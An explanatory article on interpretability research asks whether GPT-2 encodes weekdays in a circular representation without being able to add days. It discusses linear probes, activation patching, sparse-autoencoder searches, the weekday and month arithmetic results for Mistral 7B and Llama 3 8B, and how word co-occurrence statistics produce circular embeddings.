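# Whether a small language model can encode a concept cleanly without being able to compute with it

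## What it means to encode a concept and to compute with it

GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, represents the seven weekdays in order around a circle in its activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing text. But when prompted for the day a few days after a given one, it does about as well as guessing.

Both results come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025). They look odd together mostly because a person who can picture the week as a ring can also count two days along it. In a language model, representing the ring and counting along it depend on separate mechanisms, and training can produce the first without the second. Interpretability research, the study of what trained models represent and compute internally, has tools for telling the two apart. Using them requires careful wording, since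 "the model has the concept" can mean at least four things and "the model cannot do the task" at least three.

### One prompt through a transformer

Suppose GPT-2 is given the prompt "Two days from Monday is", which should continue with "Wednesday". GPT-2 is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the token's embedding. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position in the text. The lookup involves no reasoning about the sentence, so the row for "Monday" is the same in a calendar question as in a song lyric.

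From then on every token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite this vector. Each one reads it and adds something to it, so that, in the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

hℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attn(hℓ₋₁) + MLP(h′ℓ),

where h′ℓ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added along the way.

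Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. In the example, the positions of "Monday" and "is" can receive information about both "Two" and "Monday", but the position of "Two" can't receive information about "Monday" because "Monday" comes later.

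The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP can combine two pieces of information into a third if both are already in that vector.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of this division of labour. A hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two by raising the score of "Prize". Adding days to a weekday has the same structure but is more demanding, because there are 49 pairs of a weekday and a number from one to seven, and the number alone favours no answer. For example, "two" should lead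 to Wednesday after Monday and to Sunday after Friday.

Engels and colleagues traced roughly how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters and get a good share of such questions right, compute the answer. MLPs first process the weekday and the number at their own positions. A few attention heads then copy information to the last token, "is", with the weekday arriving around layers 15 to 17 of 32. Some layers later, MLPs at that last position compute the answer.

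In the last step, the readout, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If "Wednesday" has the highest score, the model has answered correctly.

### Why the day is cheap to encode and the sum is not

A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as which weekday a word names. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes features as human-interpretable input properties. Engels and colleagues formally define a feature as a function from some subset of the possible inputs to a list of numbers, such as the function that takes each integer token to its value. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to the model's behaviour. The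 looser usage suits this question better because the stricter one would settle by definition what is in dispute with GPT-2's circle.

A language model needs almost no training to encode the feature "this word is Monday". If its vocabulary has a token for "Monday", the embedding table gives that token its own vector. Even if the table were filled with random numbers, the seven weekday vectors, each hundreds of numbers long, would almost certainly be linearly independent, which is enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart without error.

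When a word's meaning depends on context, even encoding it takes some computation. A model has to use attention to draw on the words around "bank" before it can represent a river bank rather than a lender. Still, the order in which features form during training fits the difference in how much computation they need. Barez and colleagues report, from studies that followed models through training, that features of tokens and surface statistics form first and more abstract ones later.

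"The day two days later" has no row in the embedding table, and no single token in the prompt represents it. The model has to compute it from two inputs, the starting day and the number of days to add. This takes attention weights that bring the two inputs together and MLP weights that map each pair to the right day, and the model has those weights only if it learned them in training.

The circle of days in GPT-2 falls somewhere between the two. A bare lookup separates the days without ordering them, so the position of Monday between Sunday and Tuesday needs an explanation from training. But the circle is still only an arrangement of seven input words, and it doesn't imply that the later layers contain a rule for adding.

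### Probes, baselines and patching

The usual way to find out whether activations carry a property is to train a second, much simpler model on them. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor that learns to predict the property from the activations of a model whose weights are frozen. For classification, it computes Wh + b from an activation vector h and picks the label with the highest score. To probe for sentiment, an example from Ferrando and colleagues, one collects activations for positive and negative sentences, fits the probe on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest.

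A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, the score that something uninformative would reach. If 60 per cent of the test sentences are positive, a probe that always answers "positive" is right 60 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 62 per cent is very little evidence that the model encodes sentiment. With seven equally common weekdays, the baseline is one in seven. Researchers also use stronger baselines than chance, fitting probes to random representations or to randomly assigned labels, because a probe on the random embedding table above would identify every weekday correctly even though the model had learned nothing.

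A larger limitation, which no baseline can fix, is that a probe's success shows only that information is available to the probe, not that the model uses it. Layers add to the residual stream and need not erase what is already there, so an embedding can reach the last layer without any later component reading it. Barez and colleagues give such "leftover" information as one reason why high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), early probing work largely assumed that models use what probes find.

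Activation patching tests for use by changing the activations themselves. It takes two prompts and three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and position put in the saved activation from the first.

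If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried something the model uses to choose the city. Researchers repeat the third run across layers and positions to find where the effect is strong.

The choice of prompts determines what such an experiment can detect. Both prompts here ask in English for the city of a landmark, so the swap tests only what differs between them, not the language or the type of question. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result supports conclusions only about the prompts tested.

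Putting activations from a working run into a broken one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting activations from a broken run into a working one tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, the first test identifies only the final neuron, because restoring one of its two inputs has no effect while the other is still wrong. The second test identifies the neuron, the head and both words. Some models also have backup components that take over when a researcher disables the main one, so disabling an important component can have only a weak effect.

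Swapping a whole activation vector is too crude for a question about the weekday circle, since the vector holds much else besides. The remedy is to replace only the part that lies in the circle's plane. If h is the original activation, h′ the one from the other prompt, and P the projection onto the plane, the patched activation is

h + P(h′ − h).

The rest of the vector stays the same, so if the answer now fits the new day, the change in the plane caused it.

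### Four claims about an encoding

We can use these instruments to say more exactly what someone might mean by "the model has the concept of weekdays". The claims below run from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What it means for weekdays | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe recovers which day a word names | Probe accuracy above a stated baseline |
| Cleanly encoded | The days can be decoded and also lie in order on a circle | A measurement of the arrangement as well |
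| Used | Moving the encoding from Monday to Friday, and changing nothing else, moves the answer by four days | Patching limited to the circle's plane |
| Enough to solve the task | With the rest of the model's machinery, it yields the right day across the set of questions | Accuracy on the task |

A property can be decodable without being cleanly arranged. In the random table, for example, a probe identifies every day correctly, even though Monday is no nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday, except by chance.

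A model may encode a concept in a clean arrangement without using that arrangement. Engels and colleagues cite Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who found that GPT-2's representations of the numbers from 0 to 100 trace a U-shaped curve that was not causal in the task they studied. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a decodable but unused encoding "inert". It describes models that encode the same structure about equally well under two prompt formats but use it reliably under only one. Whether a model uses an encoding therefore depends on the response we consider. GPT-2's circle might not help it add days but still help it predict an ordinary next word, and no score on an addition task could rule that out.

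A model can use an encoding and still answer incorrectly. Engels and colleagues changed the position on the weekday circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the answers shifted accordingly. But the two models solved only 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions. A model can read the day from a good encoding and go wrong at any later step, such as handling the number or combining it with the day.

A later one of the four claims can hold even when the one before it fails. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models trained to count objects. Probes read the count accurately from some activations in the last layer, but patching those activations left the prediction unchanged. Patching activations in the middle layers changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. These are vision models, so the result is only a warning for language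 models, but it seems right that a failed linear probe does not show that information is absent or unused.

The features that can be decoded from a model often overlap with those it uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features a probe relies on from those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features in both groups flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on. A probe is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for the features a model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly limits probes to generating hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

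### What "cannot" and "small" mean

In its weakest sense, "the model cannot add weekdays" means that the model fails a given prompt, which can reflect the wording more than the ability. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do well on questions about months, which amount to addition that wraps around at 12, but get only trivial accuracy on "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which poses the same kind of sum in mathematical notation. Testing only the second prompt would wrongly suggest that these models cannot do modular addition.

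In a stronger sense, a model cannot compute with a concept if it fails under every prompt anyone has tried, including prompts that change the wording, give worked examples or leave room to write out intermediate steps. This conclusion depends on how thoroughly people have searched for a prompt that works. As Barez and colleagues note, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify its absence.

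A model is unable to compute with a concept in the strongest sense if it fails at a task that requires the concept even after further training on that task. Such a failure comes closest to showing a limit of the model's architecture or size, although the training may also have used too little data or poor settings. Success after training does not show that the original model could do the task, because training changes the weights. The training may have connected an existing encoding to a new calculation, or created both.

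The published GPT-2 result supports the first sense. Engels and colleagues used one prompt template for weekdays and one for months. They compared only the scores of valid answers, so GPT-2 could not fail merely by giving an invalid answer the highest score. The result leaves open whether another prompt, or some training, would produce better answers.

"Small" has no agreed meaning either. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) notes the lack of a clear definition and uses a limit of fewer than 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) includes models with up to 7 billion and cites earlier studies that included models with up to 20 billion, while *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million. A sensible working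 limit here is a few billion, with each model's parameter count always stated.

GPT-2 counts as small at every size. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the weekday circle comes from the smallest. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B are the larger models for comparison. They are also several years newer than GPT-2 and were trained on different data, so a difference between them and GPT-2 is not by itself evidence that size matters.

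## Circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B

Engels and colleagues found GPT-2's weekday circle while testing the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis holds that a language model represents every feature along a single direction, so that each activation vector is a sum of a few such directions. A circle of weekdays would be a counterexample, because it takes two numbers to specify a position in the circle's plane. To find counterexamples without choosing their subject in advance, the researchers searched the activations automatically and then inspected the results.

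### A search that did not start from weekdays

The search relied on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activation vectors as sums of a few vectors from a long list. For an activation vector x it computes

x̂ = D · ReLU(Ex),

where E and D are matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the list, whose entries go by the name of dictionary vectors, and ReLU(Ex) gives the amount of each one in the sum. Training pushes the autoencoder to keep x̂ close to x while using few dictionary vectors for any one x.

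The autoencoder can help find circles even though it breaks activations into single directions. Two dictionary vectors could span a circle's plane, but the autoencoder would then need both of them for almost every point, which the penalty on using many vectors discourages. It does better with a larger number of vectors that fan out around the circle, each covering its own stretch. Adjacent vectors in the fan point in similar directions, so a cluster of similar dictionary vectors may be the pieces of one feature with two or more dimensions.

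Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, with two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space. Sorting the dictionary vectors into two clusters recovered both circles almost exactly.

For GPT-2, the researchers used an autoencoder that Joseph Bloom had already trained on layer 7 of the 124-million-parameter version. They grouped its roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. For each cluster, they ran activations through the autoencoder, set every dictionary vector outside the cluster to zero, and plotted the result along its principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. They inspected about 500 clusters by hand. Three stood out because their points lay in order around a circle, one for weekdays, one for months, and one for the years of the twentieth century.

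The weekday circle shows up in the second and third principal components. The first mostly measures how strongly the cluster responds, which sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone. These plots also leave out everything in the activation that doesn't belong to the cluster. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) show how much this matters in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They took about 33,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday and measured where Llama-3.1-8B places the day. In the plane of the weekday circle, the points for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. When they gave each excerpt all seven endings in turn and subtracted the average of the seven positions, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. The preceding text mostly moves all seven days together, so the circle is clean relative to its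 context, even though "Monday" has no fixed place in the plane.

### What the two indices measure

A clear pattern in a two-dimensional plot could still come from two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes splits it into lower-dimensional parts that either are statistically independent or never occur together. They suggest that the latitude and longitude of place names might be independent. Breeds of dog would never occur together if each breed has its own direction.

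The separability index is the smallest estimated mutual information between the two coordinates (how many bits you learn about one coordinate from the other) when the axes are rotated through 1,000 angles. If it is high, no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around some straight line. A high share suggests that much of the supposedly two-dimensional feature lies along a line.

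GPT-2's weekday circle has a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. An artificial feature built to be irreducible scored 2.68 bits and 0.18, and one built to be reducible scored 0.37 bits and 0.64. The weekdays fall in between on both indices, which is one reason to treat irreducibility as a matter of degree.

To compare clusters, they averaged each index over several planes and multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Among the 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A second way of combining the indices put weekdays 8th and years 12th but months 105th, so the result for months depends considerably on the formula. Since the three clusters had already been picked by eye, the ranks mainly confirm that they are unusual. The indices don't measure whether points form a circle or fall in calendar order, which has to be judged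 from the plots. They also involve no intervention on the model, so they can support the claim that GPT-2 encodes weekdays cleanly but not that it uses the encoding.

The same kind of search also found circles in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for that model, each with 65,536 dictionary vectors, and inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters from layer 8. Weekdays and months again lay in order, and related words fell among them, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

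The researchers used no autoencoder for Llama 3 8B. They plotted the principal components of its activations at the day or month word in arithmetic prompts, and saw circles in many layers. They did the same for Mistral 7B but report no such plot for GPT-2. So they found GPT-2's circle using one set of inputs and its failure at arithmetic using another. It would be surprising if the circle vanished on the arithmetic prompts, where "Monday" is the same token, but they do not check this.

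### The questions, the scores and chance

The weekday prompts took the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with every starting day and every number from one to seven, for 49 questions. The month prompts took the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with every starting month and every number from one to twelve, for 144 questions. An answer counted as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the valid answers.

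| | Parameters | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | about 7 billion | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 8 billion | 29 | 143 |
| Random guessing, average | | 7 | 12 |

Random guessing gets 49 × 1/7 = 7 weekday questions right on average, with a standard deviation of √(49 × 1/7 × 6/7) ≈ 2.4. For months, the average is 144 × 1/12 = 12 and the standard deviation is √(144 × 1/12 × 11/12) ≈ 3.3. GPT-2 is less than half a standard deviation above chance on weekdays and a little over half a standard deviation below chance on months. The two larger models are at least about nine standard deviations above chance on both.

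A model can score 7 out of 49 without guessing. If it identifies the starting day perfectly but ignores the number, it gives the same answer every time for a given day, and that answer is correct for exactly one of the seven numbers. A model that uses the number but ignores the day also scores 7. GPT-2's score of 8 therefore shows that it doesn't reliably combine the two, but it may still register one or both. A list of its answers would help to separate these cases, but Engels and colleagues give one only for the larger models.

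The weekday test is also too short to rule out a slight ability. A model with a true accuracy of 25 per cent would score 8 or lower about one time in ten. The month test gives stronger evidence against a slight ability, since a model with a true accuracy of even 15 per cent would score 10 or lower less than one time in a hundred.

The larger models fail in quite different ways. Of Mistral 7B's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are one day too early, and 16 come from questions that add five, six or seven days. It gets all seven questions about "seven days from" a day wrong, although the answer is the starting day. On months, 17 of its 19 errors are one month too early. You would expect near misses like these from a roughly correct sum on an ordered scale rather than from guessing.

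Llama 3 8B's 20 wrong weekday answers are all Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. It even gives Tuesday as the day after Thursday. It almost certainly has a way of adding around a cycle, since it misses only one month question in 144. A bias towards a few day names late in the computation would fit the errors better, though the errors alone can't establish that.

Accuracy on this task also varies between experiments, so a single weekday score is a rough measure of what a model can do. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used 49 questions with almost the same wording, again comparing only the scores of the seven days, and reports 86 per cent for Llama, 59 per cent for Mistral and 77 per cent for Qwen. Engels and colleagues found a similar 63 per cent for Mistral but only 59 per cent for Llama. A different Llama release or the small change in wording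 could explain the difference.

What Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have learned about calendar words also doesn't carry over to mathematical notation, since both fail bare prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

### Moving the day along the circle

A model that represents days on a circle and answers correctly might not use the circle to get its answers. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by changing the day's position on the circle and checking whether the answer changed.

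They first fitted what they call a circular probe. It takes the five largest principal components of the activation at the weekday token and predicts the point

c(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)),

where α numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. For months, 12 takes the place of 7. The fitted probe picks out a plane in which the days lie close to a circle of radius one.

To turn a question about Monday into one about Friday, they put Friday's point into that plane and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. In symbols, the new activation is

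x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c(α′) − PWx̄).

Here x̄ is the average activation, W projects it onto the five components, P is the probe, P⁺ is its pseudoinverse (which turns a point on the circle back into five components), and α′ is the new day.

This differs from the plane-only patch described earlier, which leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The rest may contain other traces of Monday, which later layers could use to shift the answer back toward the one for Monday. Averaging removes these traces. It also tests whether the two coordinates are sufficient, because they become the only information about the day that later layers receive from that position.

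They ran 294 such interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, at every layer. For comparison, they also replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. In the early layers, changing the two coordinates moved the scores from the old answer towards the new one almost as much as the full replacement did. It usually worked better than swapping all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation alone. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, because attention heads had by then copied the day from its original position to the last token.

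In another experiment on layer 5 of Mistral 7B, the researchers moved the activation to a grid of points at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. Most of these points don't correspond to a weekday. The model's answer depended on the angle, as expected for a circular code.

The circles described so far came from probes fitted to the task's own prompts. Engels and colleagues also intervened in the plane that the autoencoder search had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. This left the old answer's score 2.01 below the new one's on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe fitted directly to layer 8. When they applied both planes two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, but the fitted probe had almost no effect. This result is relevant to GPT-2, whose circle came from the same sort of search. It shows that the search can find a plane that a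 model uses, but not that models use every plane the search finds.

The paper reports no intervention on GPT-2. The model's accuracy on the arithmetic task is at chance, so there are no correct answers for an intervention to redirect. Researchers could still move the circle and record whether any of GPT-2's predictions change, ideally on a weekday task that it solves. Until then, it is unclear whether GPT-2 doesn't use the circle at all or just doesn't use it for addition.

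Mistral 7B also has a representation of the answer, which a plain plot of the principal components does not reveal. Engels and colleagues found it by predicting the activations at the last token from the starting day and the number, each treated separately, and examining what the regression left unexplained. In layer 17 the two inputs explain 94 per cent of the variation, so there is little sign of a combined result. By layer 29 they explain only 70 per cent, and adding a circle for the answer raises this to 85 per cent. In layer 25 the unexplained part, plotted by answer, forms a clear circle of weekdays. These results do not show how a network might get from input circles to an answer circle, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B relies on ordinary base-10 addition instead.

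Evidence that positions between the weekdays on the circle have meaning is mixed. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, putting "very early on" before a weekday shifted the activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

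They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring. That seems right for Llama-3.1-8B, and it doesn't undermine the interventions on whole days, because adding days never requires a position between Monday and Tuesday.

### What GPT-2 can do with weekdays

GPT-2 does have one weekday skill beyond recognising the names. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave the 124-million-parameter version prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and found that it completed all seven correctly. They then identified the components responsible.

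Two attention heads perform most of the computation. Head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting from zero) turns the day into its successor. It was the only head whose output, when converted directly into token scores, ranked the right day above the other six in every prompt. Head 10.3 copies the day named in the prompt, which helps to keep the answer a weekday but also favours repeating the same day. The MLP in layer 9 counteracts that by lowering the score of the day already named.

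They confirmed this account by building a much smaller circuit from just those two heads and the MLPs of layers 0 and 9, with the heads' attention fixed on the weekday. It still gave the right answer for all seven prompts. The same circuit also named the next month correctly in every case but one, where it gave "Aug" instead of "August".

Naming the next day is much simpler than adding days, because there are only seven inputs, each with one fixed answer. Once a head attends to the weekday, it multiplies the vector there by a fixed matrix. The seven weekday vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so some matrix can map each one to its successor, however they are arranged. The task therefore doesn't require a circle or a way to combine a day with a number. If GPT-2 answered all 49 addition questions by naming the next day, it would get only the seven "one day from" questions right.

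It is unknown whether head 9.1 uses the circle anyway. The circle is in layer 7, early enough for a head in layer 9 to use it, and the post suggests that the head may perform something like a rotation from one item to the next, but doesn't explain the mechanism. In a follow-up paper, *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads of this kind in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2. They traced the handling of numbers partly to features that respond to the last digit. Changing those features failed to steer weekdays, so the best-understood part of the mechanism does not explain how the heads handle weekdays.

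A model's poor performance on a task does not prove that it lacks a component able to do it. The post also reports that the complete GPT-2 model was bad at naming the next number, even for numbers up to 10, but a stripped-down circuit around head 9.1, with attention fixed on the number, got 83 of the first 100 right. GPT-2 had a component that could do the task, but the rest of the model failed to give it the right input or outweighed its output. Nobody has found a comparable hidden component for adding weekdays, and a head that only steps forward by one would not be enough.

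These results show at most that GPT-2 cannot do general weekday addition with the prompt that Engels and colleagues used. It can perform at least one fixed operation on weekdays, and may use their circular arrangement to do so.

### The gap between 124 million and 7 billion parameters

Engels and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with two much larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which also differ from it in age, training data and number of layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and the larger models have 32, so it has fewer steps in which to combine a day and a number and work out the result. A model of GPT-2's size may also depend more on worked examples, which the prompts did not include.

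Gupta and colleagues found some evidence of the circle in a model of intermediate size, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They averaged its activations for each weekday, and the shortest closed path through the seven averages visits them in calendar order. GPT-2 XL showed weaker signs of seven separate states than the larger models did. Its later activations were 1.34 times as sensitive to movement along the ring between days as at the days themselves, compared with 3.71 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 6.68 times in Mistral 7B. Gupta and colleagues did not measure how well GPT-2 XL adds days.

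In 2026 an informal replication also found a weekday circle in Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The prompts did involve sums, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and the activations came from the last token in layer 20 of 26. The days were in the right order but unevenly spaced, with gaps between neighbours ranging from 5 to 25 per cent of the circle, compared with 14 per cent for even spacing. The activations were grouped by the day the model was about to name, so the circle represents the answer rather than the day in the question. A model could produce such a circle and still name the wrong day, and the replication does not report the model's accuracy.

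The closest evidence on task ability at this scale comes from Xu (2026), *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu tested whether Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token, could continue short sequences of days, months, ordinals or numbers. Disabling five attention heads lowered OLMo 1B's accuracy by 81 percentage points and Pythia 1B's by 38, so they must have continued at least those shares of the sequences correctly beforehand. Continuing a sequence doesn't involve adding a variable number of days. It is the same kind of skill as naming tomorrow, which GPT-2 can already do with 124 million parameters.

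Nobody seems to have published scores on the 49 weekday questions for any model between GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B in size, so it is unclear whether addition appears gradually or suddenly as models grow, or whether it depends more on training data than on size. The Pythia models would be good candidates for testing this because they range from tens of millions to 12 billion parameters and share the same training data.

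## How word statistics produce clean encodings without any calculation

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word, whatever sentence it appears in. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from large collections of text. A table of them resembles the embedding table at the start of a language model, but no layers follow it, so nothing can combine "two" with "January" to get "March". Yet when the vectors for the twelve months are plotted along their first two principal components, they lie in calendar order around a circle.

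In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found this circle in vectors they computed from English Wikipedia, and derived it mathematically from how often pairs of months appear near each other. If their derivation is right, a language model can acquire a circle of months just by learning which words tend to occur together, even if it never learns to add.

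### From word counts to a circle

Word2vec goes through a text, pulling together the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushing apart those of unrelated words. The only information it draws on is how often each pair of words falls within a short stretch of text. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of words i and j occurring together in this way, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their separate frequencies. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between the two words as

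Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The association between two words is zero if they occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than independence would predict. In earlier work, Karkada and other co-authors showed that word2vec approximately fits the word vectors so that the dot product of any two equals the association between their words, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

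One can therefore work out the word vectors without running the training. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. To get the word vectors, one finds the eigenvectors of the table of associations and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each word's coordinates are its entries in the scaled eigenvectors.

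In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. January and February are about as strongly associated as June and July. The table of these associations is therefore close to a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sine and cosine waves, whatever numbers it contains.

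An example with four seasons shows how the waves become a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This matrix has four eigenvectors, shown here before scaling to unit length:

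| Eigenvalue | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

You can check the second of these by multiplying it by the winter row, which gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, as it should.

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2 gives every season the same coordinate, so it disappears when we subtract the average, as principal component analysis does. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.8 place winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). These points lie in order on a circle. The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle in the vectors for months.

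The order comes from the difference between 0.5 and 0.2. If every season had an association of 0.3 with every other, the three eigenvalues left after centring would all be 0.7. Each season would be equally far from the other three, and no plane would show them in a preferred order. With the original numbers, the circle reflects how neighbouring seasons occur together in the text more often than opposite ones. No step of the derivation involves moving from one season to the next.

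For real months, the association falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The theory predicts that the slowest wave, with one cycle per year, has the largest eigenvalues. The two largest principal components should therefore show a plain circle, with faster waves appearing only in later components. The predictions match the relative sizes of these components in the Wikipedia vectors, but usually not their absolute sizes. The theory also predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that the association no longer depends on the interval alone.

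Karkada and colleagues also found the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B. In the static table, "May" lies away from its place on the circle because "may" is also a verb. It stays out of place through all of Gemma's layers if the prompt is just the name of the month, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May", the displacement fades from layer to layer. Gemma's layers therefore help pick out the right sense of the word, but the circle itself doesn't depend on this.

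These measurements cover months, calendar dates, years and US states. Karkada and colleagues also offer the theory as an explanation of weekday circles, but they didn't measure how often weekday names occur together. The theory is a plausible explanation of the weekday circle in GPT-2, but it hasn't been tested on that case.

### Circles without month pairs, and other shapes

Word statistics can place "January" next to "February" even without information about how often the two appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every entry for a pair of months in their table of associations to zero, as if months occurred independently of one another. They left all the other entries alone. They describe the test as deleting every sentence in which two months occur together, but they edited only the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

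The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Months that are close together in the year have similar associations with thousands of seasonal words, so their vectors are close together even if the months never appear together. The circle still appeared in a much smaller table containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. When the researchers used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead, the order was lost.

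This robustness depends on compression. The vectors in the main test had 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, too few to reproduce every entry of the table. They had to capture patterns that many words share, such as the time of year. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects a pattern spread over thousands of words. Language models are similarly compressed. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has 2,304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens.

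*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to symmetries other than a shift around a cycle. A symmetry here is any way of exchanging words that leaves their associations unchanged, such as replacing every month with the next one. The paper proved that the set of these exchanges determines which shapes the vectors can take, while the particular text determines how large each component is.

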